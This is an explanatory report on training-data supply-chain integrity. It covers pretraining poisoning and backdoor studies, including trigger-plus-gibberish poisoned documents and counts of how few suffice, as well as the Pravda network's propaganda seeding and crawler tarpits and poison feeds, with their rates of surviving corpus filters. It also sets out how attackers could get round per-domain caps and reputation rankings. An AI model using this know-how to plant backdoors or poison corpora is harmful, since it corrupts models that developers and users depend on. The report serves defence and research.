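# Provenance and Supply-Chain Integrity of Training Data for Large Models

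## How a training corpus is assembled and where it can be tampered with

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Developers gather most of the corpus automatically from the public web and use it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They then tune the model on much smaller sets of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Developers usually measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

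Strangers wrote nearly all of that text, and some of them may have written it to influence models. A poisoned document is one that somebody has planted or altered so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary testing misses it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on such backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet its outside data fully, and describe cleanly removing a backdoor from a finished model as an unsolved problem. Much of the defence therefore has to happen before training, by establishing where each document came from, showing that nobody has changed it since, and keeping planted text out.

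### One page's route into a model

Most of what outsiders know about this route comes from open corpora, which take nearly all of their raw material from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, built FineWeb from 96 of those snapshots. Two other corpora with public pipelines are DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) and Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl accounts for all of FineWeb and DCLM and for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. Commercial developers tend not to disclose how they build their corpora, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, so measurements on the open pipelines apply to commercial models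 only by analogy.

A cycling club's website might have an article on brake repair with a comment box underneath. The club can tell crawlers, programs that request pages automatically, to stay away, and many sites do. If a crawler does fetch the page, Common Crawl stores the server's response as a WARC file, which contains the full HTML and details of the request, and as a WET file, which contains only the text. Later changes to the live page don't affect these copies. If someone posts a comment an hour before the crawl and the club deletes it an hour after, the comment stays in the archive.

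The corpus builder then extracts the readable text. Penedo and colleagues found that the WET files kept too much menu text and boilerplate, so they ran their own extraction tool over the WARC files. This step determines which parts of a page can reach a model. Graf and colleagues found that most reader comments survive extraction but automatically placed advertisements do not appear in the extracted text, so an attacker cannot insert text into the corpus by buying such ads.

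Next, a small classifier estimates the language, and FineWeb keeps a page only if its score for English is at least 0.65. Some quality filters are simple rules, such as a blocklist of adult sites and limits on repetition. Dolma 3 adds a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, with a separate threshold for each topic. Deduplication then removes identical or nearly identical documents. Within each snapshot, FineWeb groups pages that are at least 75% alike and keeps one page from each group at random. FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, 20 trillion after deduplication, and 15 trillion after the final filters.

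If the brake article is still there, the model developer mixes it with text from other sources, such as encyclopedias, code, research papers, books and perhaps material bought from a vendor. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but that figure can understate its share of the training data because developers often upsample it, which means they show its articles to the model more than once. A tokeniser then turns the text into a sequence of numbers, which the training program usually reads once or a few times. Unless the developer has kept a record linking the numbers to the club's page, nobody can now tell where they came from.

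Each stage has its own operator and its own opening for somebody else.

| Stage | Who runs it | Who else could add or change text |
|---|---|---|
| Live page | Site owner | Commenters and other outside authors; the hosting company; whoever takes over the site |
| Crawl | Common Crawl, or the developer's own crawler | The site's operator or host, by sending the crawler a different page from the one people see |
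| Stored archive | The crawl's operator | An insider or intruder with write access; where a corpus is only a list of addresses, whoever controls those addresses later ("split-view" poisoning) |
| Extraction, language detection, filtering, deduplication | Corpus builder | An insider who edits code, thresholds or blocklists; the maintainer of a software library in the pipeline |
| Mixing | Model developer | Data vendors and contractors; an insider who changes the proportions |
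| Tokenisation and training | Model developer | An insider or intruder who can write to the prepared files |

An outside author, at the top of the table, cannot choose which pages the crawler visits or which documents the filters keep, and so can only post widely. Text written for crawlers can still get through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched two crawls and found one page from a tarpit, a server that traps crawlers in an endless set of generated pages, in the released version of FineWeb. Few people have the access of an insider near the bottom of the table, but any one of them could insert exact text after every filter has run.

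### Integrity, provenance and harmlessness

Discussions of "trusted data" often conflate three questions: whether the data has changed since a stated moment (integrity), where it came from and who has handled it (provenance), and whether a model trained on it will behave as its developer intends. Two standard tools help answer the first two questions, but not the third. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, and a digital signature shows which key holder vouched for a given hash.

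Suppose a stranger comments under the brake article with two sensible sentences, a rare phrase, then a paragraph of gibberish. The crawler collects the page that night. The corpus builder hashes the archive file, signs the hash and publishes both. A year later a developer downloads the file, confirms that its hash matches and verifies the signature. The provenance record is also accurate, with the right address, date and archive file. Every check passes, but the gibberish is still there because it was in the file before the builder signed it.

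Harmless data can also fail provenance or integrity checks. A page may have no traceable origin, and a file can fail its hash check because a disk flipped one bit.

Even reading every document in a corpus can miss tampering. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither occurred in the corpus. They planted other text, optimised for the purpose, which made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. A reviewer searching the documents for the bad behaviour would not have found it. Provenance provides indirect evidence by narrowing down who had the chance to write a document. It also lets a developer find everything else from a source that comes under suspicion.

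### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers at first measured the threat as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, usually used to measure its size) on it, and then tuned them into chatbots on clean data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived the tuning: producing gibberish when triggered, repeating a confidential prompt when triggered, and a bias towards certain products or false facts that needed no trigger. The fourth, giving harmful answers when triggered, did not survive. The result was worrying, but an attack that requires a fixed share of the corpus becomes less plausible as corpora grow, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

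*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows. The team, drawn largely from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget efficiently, and the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

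The backdoor was designed to make a model output gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the team measured the perplexity of its output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

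Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text lay between them. In fine-tuning, the later stage that uses small curated datasets, GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

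The headline number may not hold at larger scales or for more complex behaviours. The largest corpus in the study is under 2% of the size of FineWeb, and frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish and a change of language are also among the simplest behaviours an attacker could plant.

The study did not test later training in a realistic form. More clean pretraining slowly weakened the language backdoor. A simulated safety stage nearly erased it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 corrective examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. But those examples were German questions with English answers, chosen to undo what the team had planted, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to write them. Older experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some cause for concern, because the gibberish backdoor survived ordinary tuning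 when poison made up only 0.001% of the corpus. This was about a million tokens, a little over twice the amount in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

For a harder behaviour, 250 poisoned documents look like too few. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a model that issues commands on a user's computer, run a command of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned the pretraining corpus of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then put the models through a complete tuning process with clean data. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus left a working backdoor after tuning, but 250 poisoned documents left no measurable effect. The low-count runs used a single seed each. They also differ from the 2025 study in the behaviour, the style of the poison and the later training, so they do not show which of these explains the different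 result.

The two studies of tuning also differ in their findings on model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after tuning when the share of poisoned data was fixed. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its rival, found that tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. About 40% of it remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. Neither group trained a model close to commercial size.

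*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) adds a different qualification, finding that in fine-tuning, either too little or too much clean data can stop poisoning from working well. Its experiments planted a habit of answering in German. One model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples and no clean data never showed the habit. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once a training batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the highest rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62% however much clean data was added, up to 400,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore roughly constant only above some threshold, which depends on the model and the behaviour.

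The claim concerns targeted behaviours, not the general quality of a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as the share of corrupted tokens rises, and found an approximate power law in that share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything still has to corrupt a meaningful fraction of its corpus. A backdoor requires less corrupted text, perhaps because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

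The difficulty of protecting a growing corpus depends largely on whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of it or a fixed number of documents. At FineWeb's size, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents would make up one token in 36 million. If 250 were still enough at that scale, which their experiments did not reach, each new crawl would give an attacker more pages to write on without increasing the number of poisoned documents needed. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts on crawled pages end up in the corpus. At that rate, inserting 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting can manage.

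Spot checks are almost useless against so few poisoned documents. The two crawls searched for the tarpit page hold more than 443 million FineWeb documents. If 250 of those were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.6% chance of finding any. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to do harm and $m$ reach the filter, the filter must catch more than a fraction $1 - 250/m$ of them, whatever the size of the corpus. That threshold is 97.5% when $m$ is 10,000 and 99.975% when $m$ is a million.

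## Choosing sources: allowlists, domain reputation and per-source caps

Corpus builders can reduce the number of poisoned documents that reach the quality filter by choosing which websites to collect from. The loosest policy is to crawl everything and drop sites on a blocklist. A stricter policy ranks sites by reputation and keeps only the higher-ranked ones. The strictest policy admits only sites on an approved list, or allowlist.

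### Blocking, ranking and listing

The large open corpora rely on blocklists. FineWeb drops adult sites and Dolma 3 drops adult and spam sites. DCLM's main corpus went through some filtering of malicious addresses, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced it. Blocklists remove little legitimate text, but they list only sites that somebody has already identified, so they miss newly registered domains.

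*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough blocklist, which the Latvian company Tilde used in training a 30-billion-parameter model on 34 European languages. The team inspected the 300 most frequent domains in each language and dropped sources with more than four subdomains as probable spam. It also blocked outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The Russian text still contained propaganda, so the team sorted it into 200 topic clusters and deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

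The team's reason was that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the Russian web mostly carries the state's view of them. The team concedes that heavy filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. A topic filter would presumably also delete exiled Russian journalists' writing about the war, the text most likely to offset the propaganda. Tilde did not train a comparison model without the filters or test the finished model for political bias, so the filters' benefit is unknown.

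Ranking could in principle stop a domain that nobody has reported yet, because reputation takes time to build. The best-known score based on links is PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web search. In a web of $N$ pages, page $i$ has the score

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{PR(j)}{L(j)}$$

where the sum runs over the pages $j$ that link to $i$, $L(j)$ is the number of links on page $j$, and $d$, usually 0.85, sets how much links matter. A link from a high-scoring page with few other links is worth the most.

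The DCLM team tried selecting documents by PageRank and abandoned the method. They divided documents into fifths by PageRank, and every fifth, including the top one, produced a worse model than a random sample. The experiment measured benchmark performance, so PageRank might still keep out poisoned documents, but a builder would apparently have to accept a weaker model.

Domain age and category lists can also serve as signals, but an age limit excludes legitimate new sites along with malicious ones, and most small sites appear on no category list. A single threshold for inbound links is likely to exclude a larger share of sites in small languages, because fewer pages could link to a Maltese site than to an English one.

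An allowlist excludes all unknown domains, and corpora built only from known, openly licensed sources come close to this. This policy excludes the most text, which is a problem for languages that have little text to begin with. Tilde drew on several web-scale collections but still had only 9.8 billion unique tokens of Latvian and 0.5 billion of Maltese, compared with 397 billion of English. It already had to train on its Latvian text more than twice. Builders can also combine policies. Dolma 3 takes most of its text from the open web but adds scientific PDFs from a crawl that started from academic sites and paper repositories.

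### What a cap costs the attacker and the builder

A cap limits what any one site can contribute, whatever its reputation. If the builder keeps at most $k$ documents per domain, an attacker who needs $n$ documents needs at least $n/k$ domains, rounded up. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, so with a cap of 10 an attacker would need at least 25 domains.

Registering 25 domains isn't much of an obstacle, since an ordinary domain costs around ten US dollars a year, or about $250 for all 25. Even a cap of one document per domain would only raise the total to about $2,500. Hosting and plausible content add to the cost, but one person with a language model could supply both.

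The number of domains the attacker needs also depends on whether the builder applies the cap before or after quality filtering. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the attacker's documents would pass the filters. If the builder picks $k$ documents per domain at random and then filters them, each domain yields $kp$ on average, so the attacker needs about $250/(kp)$ domains, or 50 when $k = 10$ and $p = 0.5$. If the builder filters first, the attacker can publish enough extra documents on each domain to replace those the filters discard and still fill all $k$ places.

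The burden on the builder is much greater. Dolma 3's web pool held 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, and the last column of the table shows the minimum number of domains needed to supply that many under each cap.

| Cap per domain | Domains needed for 250 poisoned documents | Domains needed for 9.7 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 9.7 billion |
| 10 | 25 | 970 million |
| 100 | 3 | 97 million |
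| 1,000 | 1 | 9.7 million |

A cap of 10 would need far more domains than are registered worldwide, and a cap of 1,000 lets the attacker work from a single site. The loss would be worse than the table suggests, because honest text is concentrated on large sites. Under a cap of 10, a newspaper with a million articles would keep ten, the same as a new site. The builder could exempt large trusted sites, but then the cap would depend on a reputation list again, and an attacker would have a reason to get text onto the exempt sites. The published descriptions of the FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 pipelines include no such cap.

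Builders also have to decide what counts as a domain. Many blogging services give each user a separate host name, such as alice.example.com and bob.example.com. If the builder counts by host, an attacker can open 25 free blogs, each with its own allowance of ten documents. If the builder counts by registered domain, all the blogs on the service share one allowance of ten documents, which excludes millions of honest writers.

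Code hosting raises the opposite difficulty. GitHub puts its users' projects on a single host, github.com, and separates them only by URL path, so either way of counting treats millions of unrelated authors as one source. The personal websites it hosts at github.io have separate host names, so both methods treat them like blogs. A builder could count by user account on such platforms, but an attacker can create accounts more cheaply than domains.

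Caps do even less against someone who posts on other people's sites. The commenters whom Graf and colleagues consider would already have to spread their text over a very large number of pages, and if those pages belong to thousands of sites, few sites would reach the cap. Caps do help against a large volume of text from a few domains.

### How untrustworthy text acquires a good reputation

Reputation scores attach to a domain name, which can change owners. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) notes that buyers acquire expired domains for the trust still associated with them. Old links still point to the name, so the new owner inherits its link score. Domain age gives some warning if the name lapsed, because a new registration resets the creation date, but none if the previous owner sold it while it was still active. The paper describes any notion of which domains to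 trust as "ad-hoc at best".

Trusted sites also publish text that their owners did not write, such as reader comments and paid press releases. The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found an example while auditing Common Crawl for *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It was looking for articles from Glassbridge, a group of linked Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Common Crawl had archived many of the pages, but its crawler does not run the JavaScript that loads the articles, so every page the lab spot-checked lacked the article text.

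The same domains carried press releases in plain HTML, and those came through intact. One, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. When the lab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of this release, the model completed the rest almost word for word. PR Newswire, a mainstream distribution service, also carried the release, so the model may well have learned it from there, in which case a blocklist of Glassbridge domains would not have helped.

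Links from trusted sites can raise a bad site's reputation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, the reader-written corrections on X, cited Pravda network domains as sources. Any ranking that counts such links will score the network higher.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-documented attempt to fill the web with text that may be meant for models. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites look independent of each other but mostly republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

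Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites traffic estimates of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This is part of the case for thinking that the intended readers are machines. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, named the practice "LLM grooming", and its researchers make the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The motive is still inferred, and the operators may also want to saturate search results or make claims seem familiar to people by repeating them in many places.

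Most of the evidence about the network's effect concerns chatbots that can search the web while they answer. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers (Meduza, 2025). NewsGuard wrote that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", though news coverage often treated the result as proof that the network had got into training data. An operator can keep the network out of retrieved data by blocking its domains from search, without retraining the model.

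*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The researchers ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support disinformation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

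Their explanation is that chatbots fall back on Pravda where there is a data void, a topic that reliable sources barely cover. Nearly all the citations came from prompts about very specific claims that hardly anyone else had written about. This is a fair correction to the 33% figure, though the study is small: 416 answers to 13 prompts tell us much less than answers to 416 different prompts would. I also wouldn't

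 treat data voids and grooming as rival explanations. A network that publishes millions of articles is well placed to fill a void, and the team itself accepts that somebody can create one on purpose.

There is less evidence about training data. DFRLab's 2026 audit found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site has a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them easy to collect in bulk, and the lab suspects that Common Crawl's crawler had also begun to rate the domain more highly. If so, a reputation score helped the network's pages get into the crawl. Even so, 40,000 pages are only 0.002% of the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl.

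The lab could not test whether any model had absorbed these pages. Its method was to give a model an article's opening sentence and see whether it produced the rest, which requires a large model without chat tuning. The one it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the lab tried older Russian material instead. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost verbatim. The article was about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger influence campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

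DFRLab concludes from the second result that archived text is not guaranteed to be used in training. That is true, since developers filter what they take, but the test is weak evidence either way. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that occur many times, so a failed completion does not show that the text was absent. A successful completion shows that the model memorized an article, but not that it would assert the article's claims when a user asks about them.

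The lab also cites the 250-document result as grounds for alarm, but the comparison is loose. Souly and colleagues tied gibberish to a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, whereas propaganda about the war in Ukraine competes with a great deal of other writing on the subject. The comparison is closer where other writing is scarce, so the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues describe in search are probably also where planted claims would have the most effect in training.

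A cap would work better against this network than against a backdoor. A limit of ten documents per domain would cut the English site's 40,000 archived pages to ten and hold 150 separate domains to at most 1,500 documents in total. The builder would also lose documents from every honest site that exceeds the cap.

### Trusting only what many sites agree on

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* suggests accepting an item, such as an image paired with a caption, only if it appears on many different websites. This rule needs no list of trusted domains, and an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. The paper leaves testing the idea to future work.

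The rule's limits follow from simple counting. Suppose $h$ honest sites carry a true claim, $a$ sites under an attacker's control carry a false one, and the builder accepts any claim that at least $t$ sites carry. The rule accepts the true claim and rejects the false one only if

$$a < t \le h$$

so no threshold works unless the honest sites outnumber the attacker's. For the date of a famous battle, $h$ runs to many thousands and the attacker has little hope. For the history of a village or the side effects of a rare drug, $h$ might be two. Any threshold above two then deletes the truth, and a threshold of two lets in anyone with a pair of domains.

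A plain count of the sites carrying a story would do harm against the Pravda network, because a story on all 150 of its sites would pass a threshold of 100, while a careful local report that no other site picked up would fail. The sites counted have to be independent, and a builder must somehow establish that they are. Shared servers, registration details, page templates, publication times and identical text can all reveal a network. But hundreds of honest newspapers print identical text when they run the same news agency story, and many unrelated sites share a hosting company, so a rule strict enough to merge the Pravda sites into one source may merge those as well.

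The rule also does little about backdoors, because a document that ends in random tokens makes no claim for other sites to confirm. The builder could require every passage to appear elsewhere, but that would delete most original writing, and the passages left would be duplicates, which deduplication is meant to remove.

### What is left when publishers shut crawlers out

All these policies choose among the pages that a crawler can collect, and publishers have been changing which pages those are. A site's robots.txt file lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl respects the file, so corpora built from its crawls lack the pages it was not allowed to visit.

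*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by the news-rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies show that the reputable figure was 23% in September 2023, while the misinformation figure stayed below 10% throughout. Part of the gap may arise because the reputable sites in the sample tend to be more popular, and popular sites have more staff to maintain such rules.

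Some sites also refuse to serve pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is narrower for this kind of blocking. In the test, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked both Anthropic crawler names.

The study measured permissions and did not examine any corpus, but its figures give a rough idea of the effect. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites bar CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. The sites that were online included 3,299 reputable sites and 672 misinformation sites, or about five to one. Removing those that bar CCBot leaves about three to one. These ratios are of sites, not documents, and the sample does not represent the whole web. Earlier crawls still hold pages from publishers that have since barred crawling, so the shift will show most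 in text about recent events, which those crawls do not cover. Developers with money can license some of the missing journalism, but most builders of open corpora do not have that option.

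## Crawling when sites serve decoys to AI crawlers

A robots.txt rule stops only crawlers that obey it, and some site owners no longer rely on it. Their servers send suspected AI crawlers different content from what a person would see, a practice called cloaking. Cloaking also has ordinary uses, such as when a newspaper shows search engines a full article but shows readers a subscription notice. When a site uses cloaking, a corpus builder cannot assume that the stored copy of a page matches what readers saw.

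### How a site recognises a crawler

The simplest way for a site to recognize an AI crawler is by its user agent, a line in each request that names the program sending it. OpenAI's crawler, for example, sends the name GPTBot. Since any program can send any name, a careful site also checks the network address. Several large operators publish the address ranges their crawlers use, so a request that uses the name GPTBot but comes from outside OpenAI's ranges is probably from an impostor.

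A site can identify a crawler that hides its name only by its behaviour. The crawler may request pages faster than anyone could read them, or follow a link that people cannot see. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) describes a fictitious company's website that he filled with generated pages and left open to every bot. It served about a billion requests in five months. Many appeared to come from Chrome on an Android phone after a Google search, but the traffic jumped exactly on the hour. Silvers attributes it to Alibaba's Qwen.

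A server that classifies a visitor as a crawler can refuse the request, send a different page, lead the crawler into a tarpit, or serve text and code with deliberate errors. A refusal leaves a page out of the corpus but adds nothing false to it. The other responses put text into the crawl that nobody wrote for human readers.

### Four decoy systems

Nepenthes, the best-known tarpit, came out in January 2025. A site owner installs it under one path of the site and links to it. Each request to that path returns a page of random links to more such pages. Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025) notes that Nepenthes deliberately generates these pages slowly to spare the server's processor. The owner can also fill the pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple generator that picks each word based on which words followed the preceding ones in a sample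 text. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025) describes using Homer's *Iliad* as the sample. The output has normal vocabulary and roughly normal phrases but makes no sense as a whole.

In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B, the pseudonymous developer of Nepenthes, gives mixed reasons for creating it. A site can use Nepenthes defensively, to bury its real pages under worthless addresses, or offensively, to waste an AI company's computing power. He also calls it "sort of an art work" and an expression of rage at the commercial internet.

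Iocaine, by Gergely Nagy, began as a variation on Nepenthes. It works with a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request before the real site does. The proxy sends suspected crawlers to generated pages and everyone else to the real ones, so the owner doesn't have to plant any links. According to its current documentation, Iocaine's main purpose is to reduce server load, though the project's slogan is still about making "AI poisoning the norm". The documentation also describes a way to catch disguised scrapers. Some operators gather addresses with a simple crawler, then return with a real browser to fetch the pages. If those addresses exist only in the generated pages, the site can recognize the returning visitor as a scraper.

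Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, runs the most restrained of the four systems. Any customer can switch on its AI Labyrinth, which adds hidden links to a page when Cloudflare suspects that the visitor is a crawler ignoring the site's rules. The links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), the system is meant to waste the crawler's resources and to identify it, since no person would follow such links four pages deep. Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation, so a corpus that included these pages would gain bland machine-written text containing real scientific facts unrelated to the site.

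Poison Fountain is the only one of the four built mainly to make models worse. Site owners forward crawler requests to a central service run by its developer, which generates new text or code containing errors for each request. Futurism reported the project's launch in January 2026 and repeated a source's claim to The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. Other programmers have built tools that use the service. Miasma relays its output and adds links that lead back to Miasma, and *Discourse Poison Fountain* is a plugin that does something similar for web forums.

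These projects are partly a response to the cost of serving crawlers. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler hit the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day, and a site pays for that traffic whether or not it gets anything back. The objection to poisoning is that it may harm other people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that specialised models in hospitals and banks are more exposed than the big chatbots because they often have narrower data and fewer checks. A tarpit succeeds if it wastes a crawler's time, even if the developer deletes every page collected, whereas Poison Fountain has no effect until somebody trains on its output.

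### What Common Crawl picked up

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, a paper from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, traced decoys from the servers that generated them into Common Crawl. The team collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit posts and comments and narrowed them to eight public endpoints that served generated content. It then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had archived from those endpoints and checked the text, because a domain can appear in the archive without any of its decoys.

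Three of the eight had tool output in the archive. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl made 704 captures from them and stored 564 distinct documents:

| Endpoint | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made Markov tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |

The developers of the tools run all three endpoints. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight had no record in Common Crawl. Of the other four, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only rate-limit errors, one served ordinary blog posts, and one had an empty archived copy because it built its text in the visitor's browser. These results give little idea of how much poison reaches the archive from ordinary sites that have installed a tool.

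The total of 564 is also a lower bound, because the team found another 4,353 distinct documents on two sites that no Reddit post had disclosed, both run by Iocaine's developer. The team recommends that corpus builders use community disclosures as a warning signal, but a blocklist made from these disclosures would have missed almost 90% of the decoys the team found.

FineWeb's releases stop at June 2025, so they include none of those 2026 captures, but Common Crawl had already archived 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze by then. The team searched the two FineWeb crawls that should have held 36 of them and found one. Its text includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. Finding one page out of 36 is consistent with the team's own tests, in which its copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept about 3% of archived maze pages.

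### What the filters let through

For the filter tests, the team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and generated thousands of tarpit pages, then ran both through its reproductions of four public pipelines. Three of the pipelines process text (FineWeb, DCLM and Google's older C4), and the fourth prepares source code for the StarCoder2 models.

Three annotators first checked 322 samples of the Poison Fountain material for false facts, broken logic, and calls to APIs that do not exist or do not work that way. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. One sample names a baseball team that does not exist, and another refers to Python 3.20, which has not been released. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but the 66.5% has no baseline because they did not check a matching set of real code, some of which must also contain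 broken logic.

The code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of raw files from GitHub. About two-thirds of the surviving samples were defective, as before. This test assumes that someone uploads the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's data comes from repositories, not web pages. A tool called Slopinator already automates such uploads.

Survival rates for text varied far more:

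| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Rebuilt home-made tarpit | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, without final punctuation | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters remove a larger share of Poison Fountain pages than of real English web pages, while C4's filters remove about the same share of each. Among raw web pages that pass the language check, 33.2% survive FineWeb and 46.8% survive C4. Poison Fountain pages survive both sets of filters more often than raw web pages overall, but most raw pages fail only because they are not in English.

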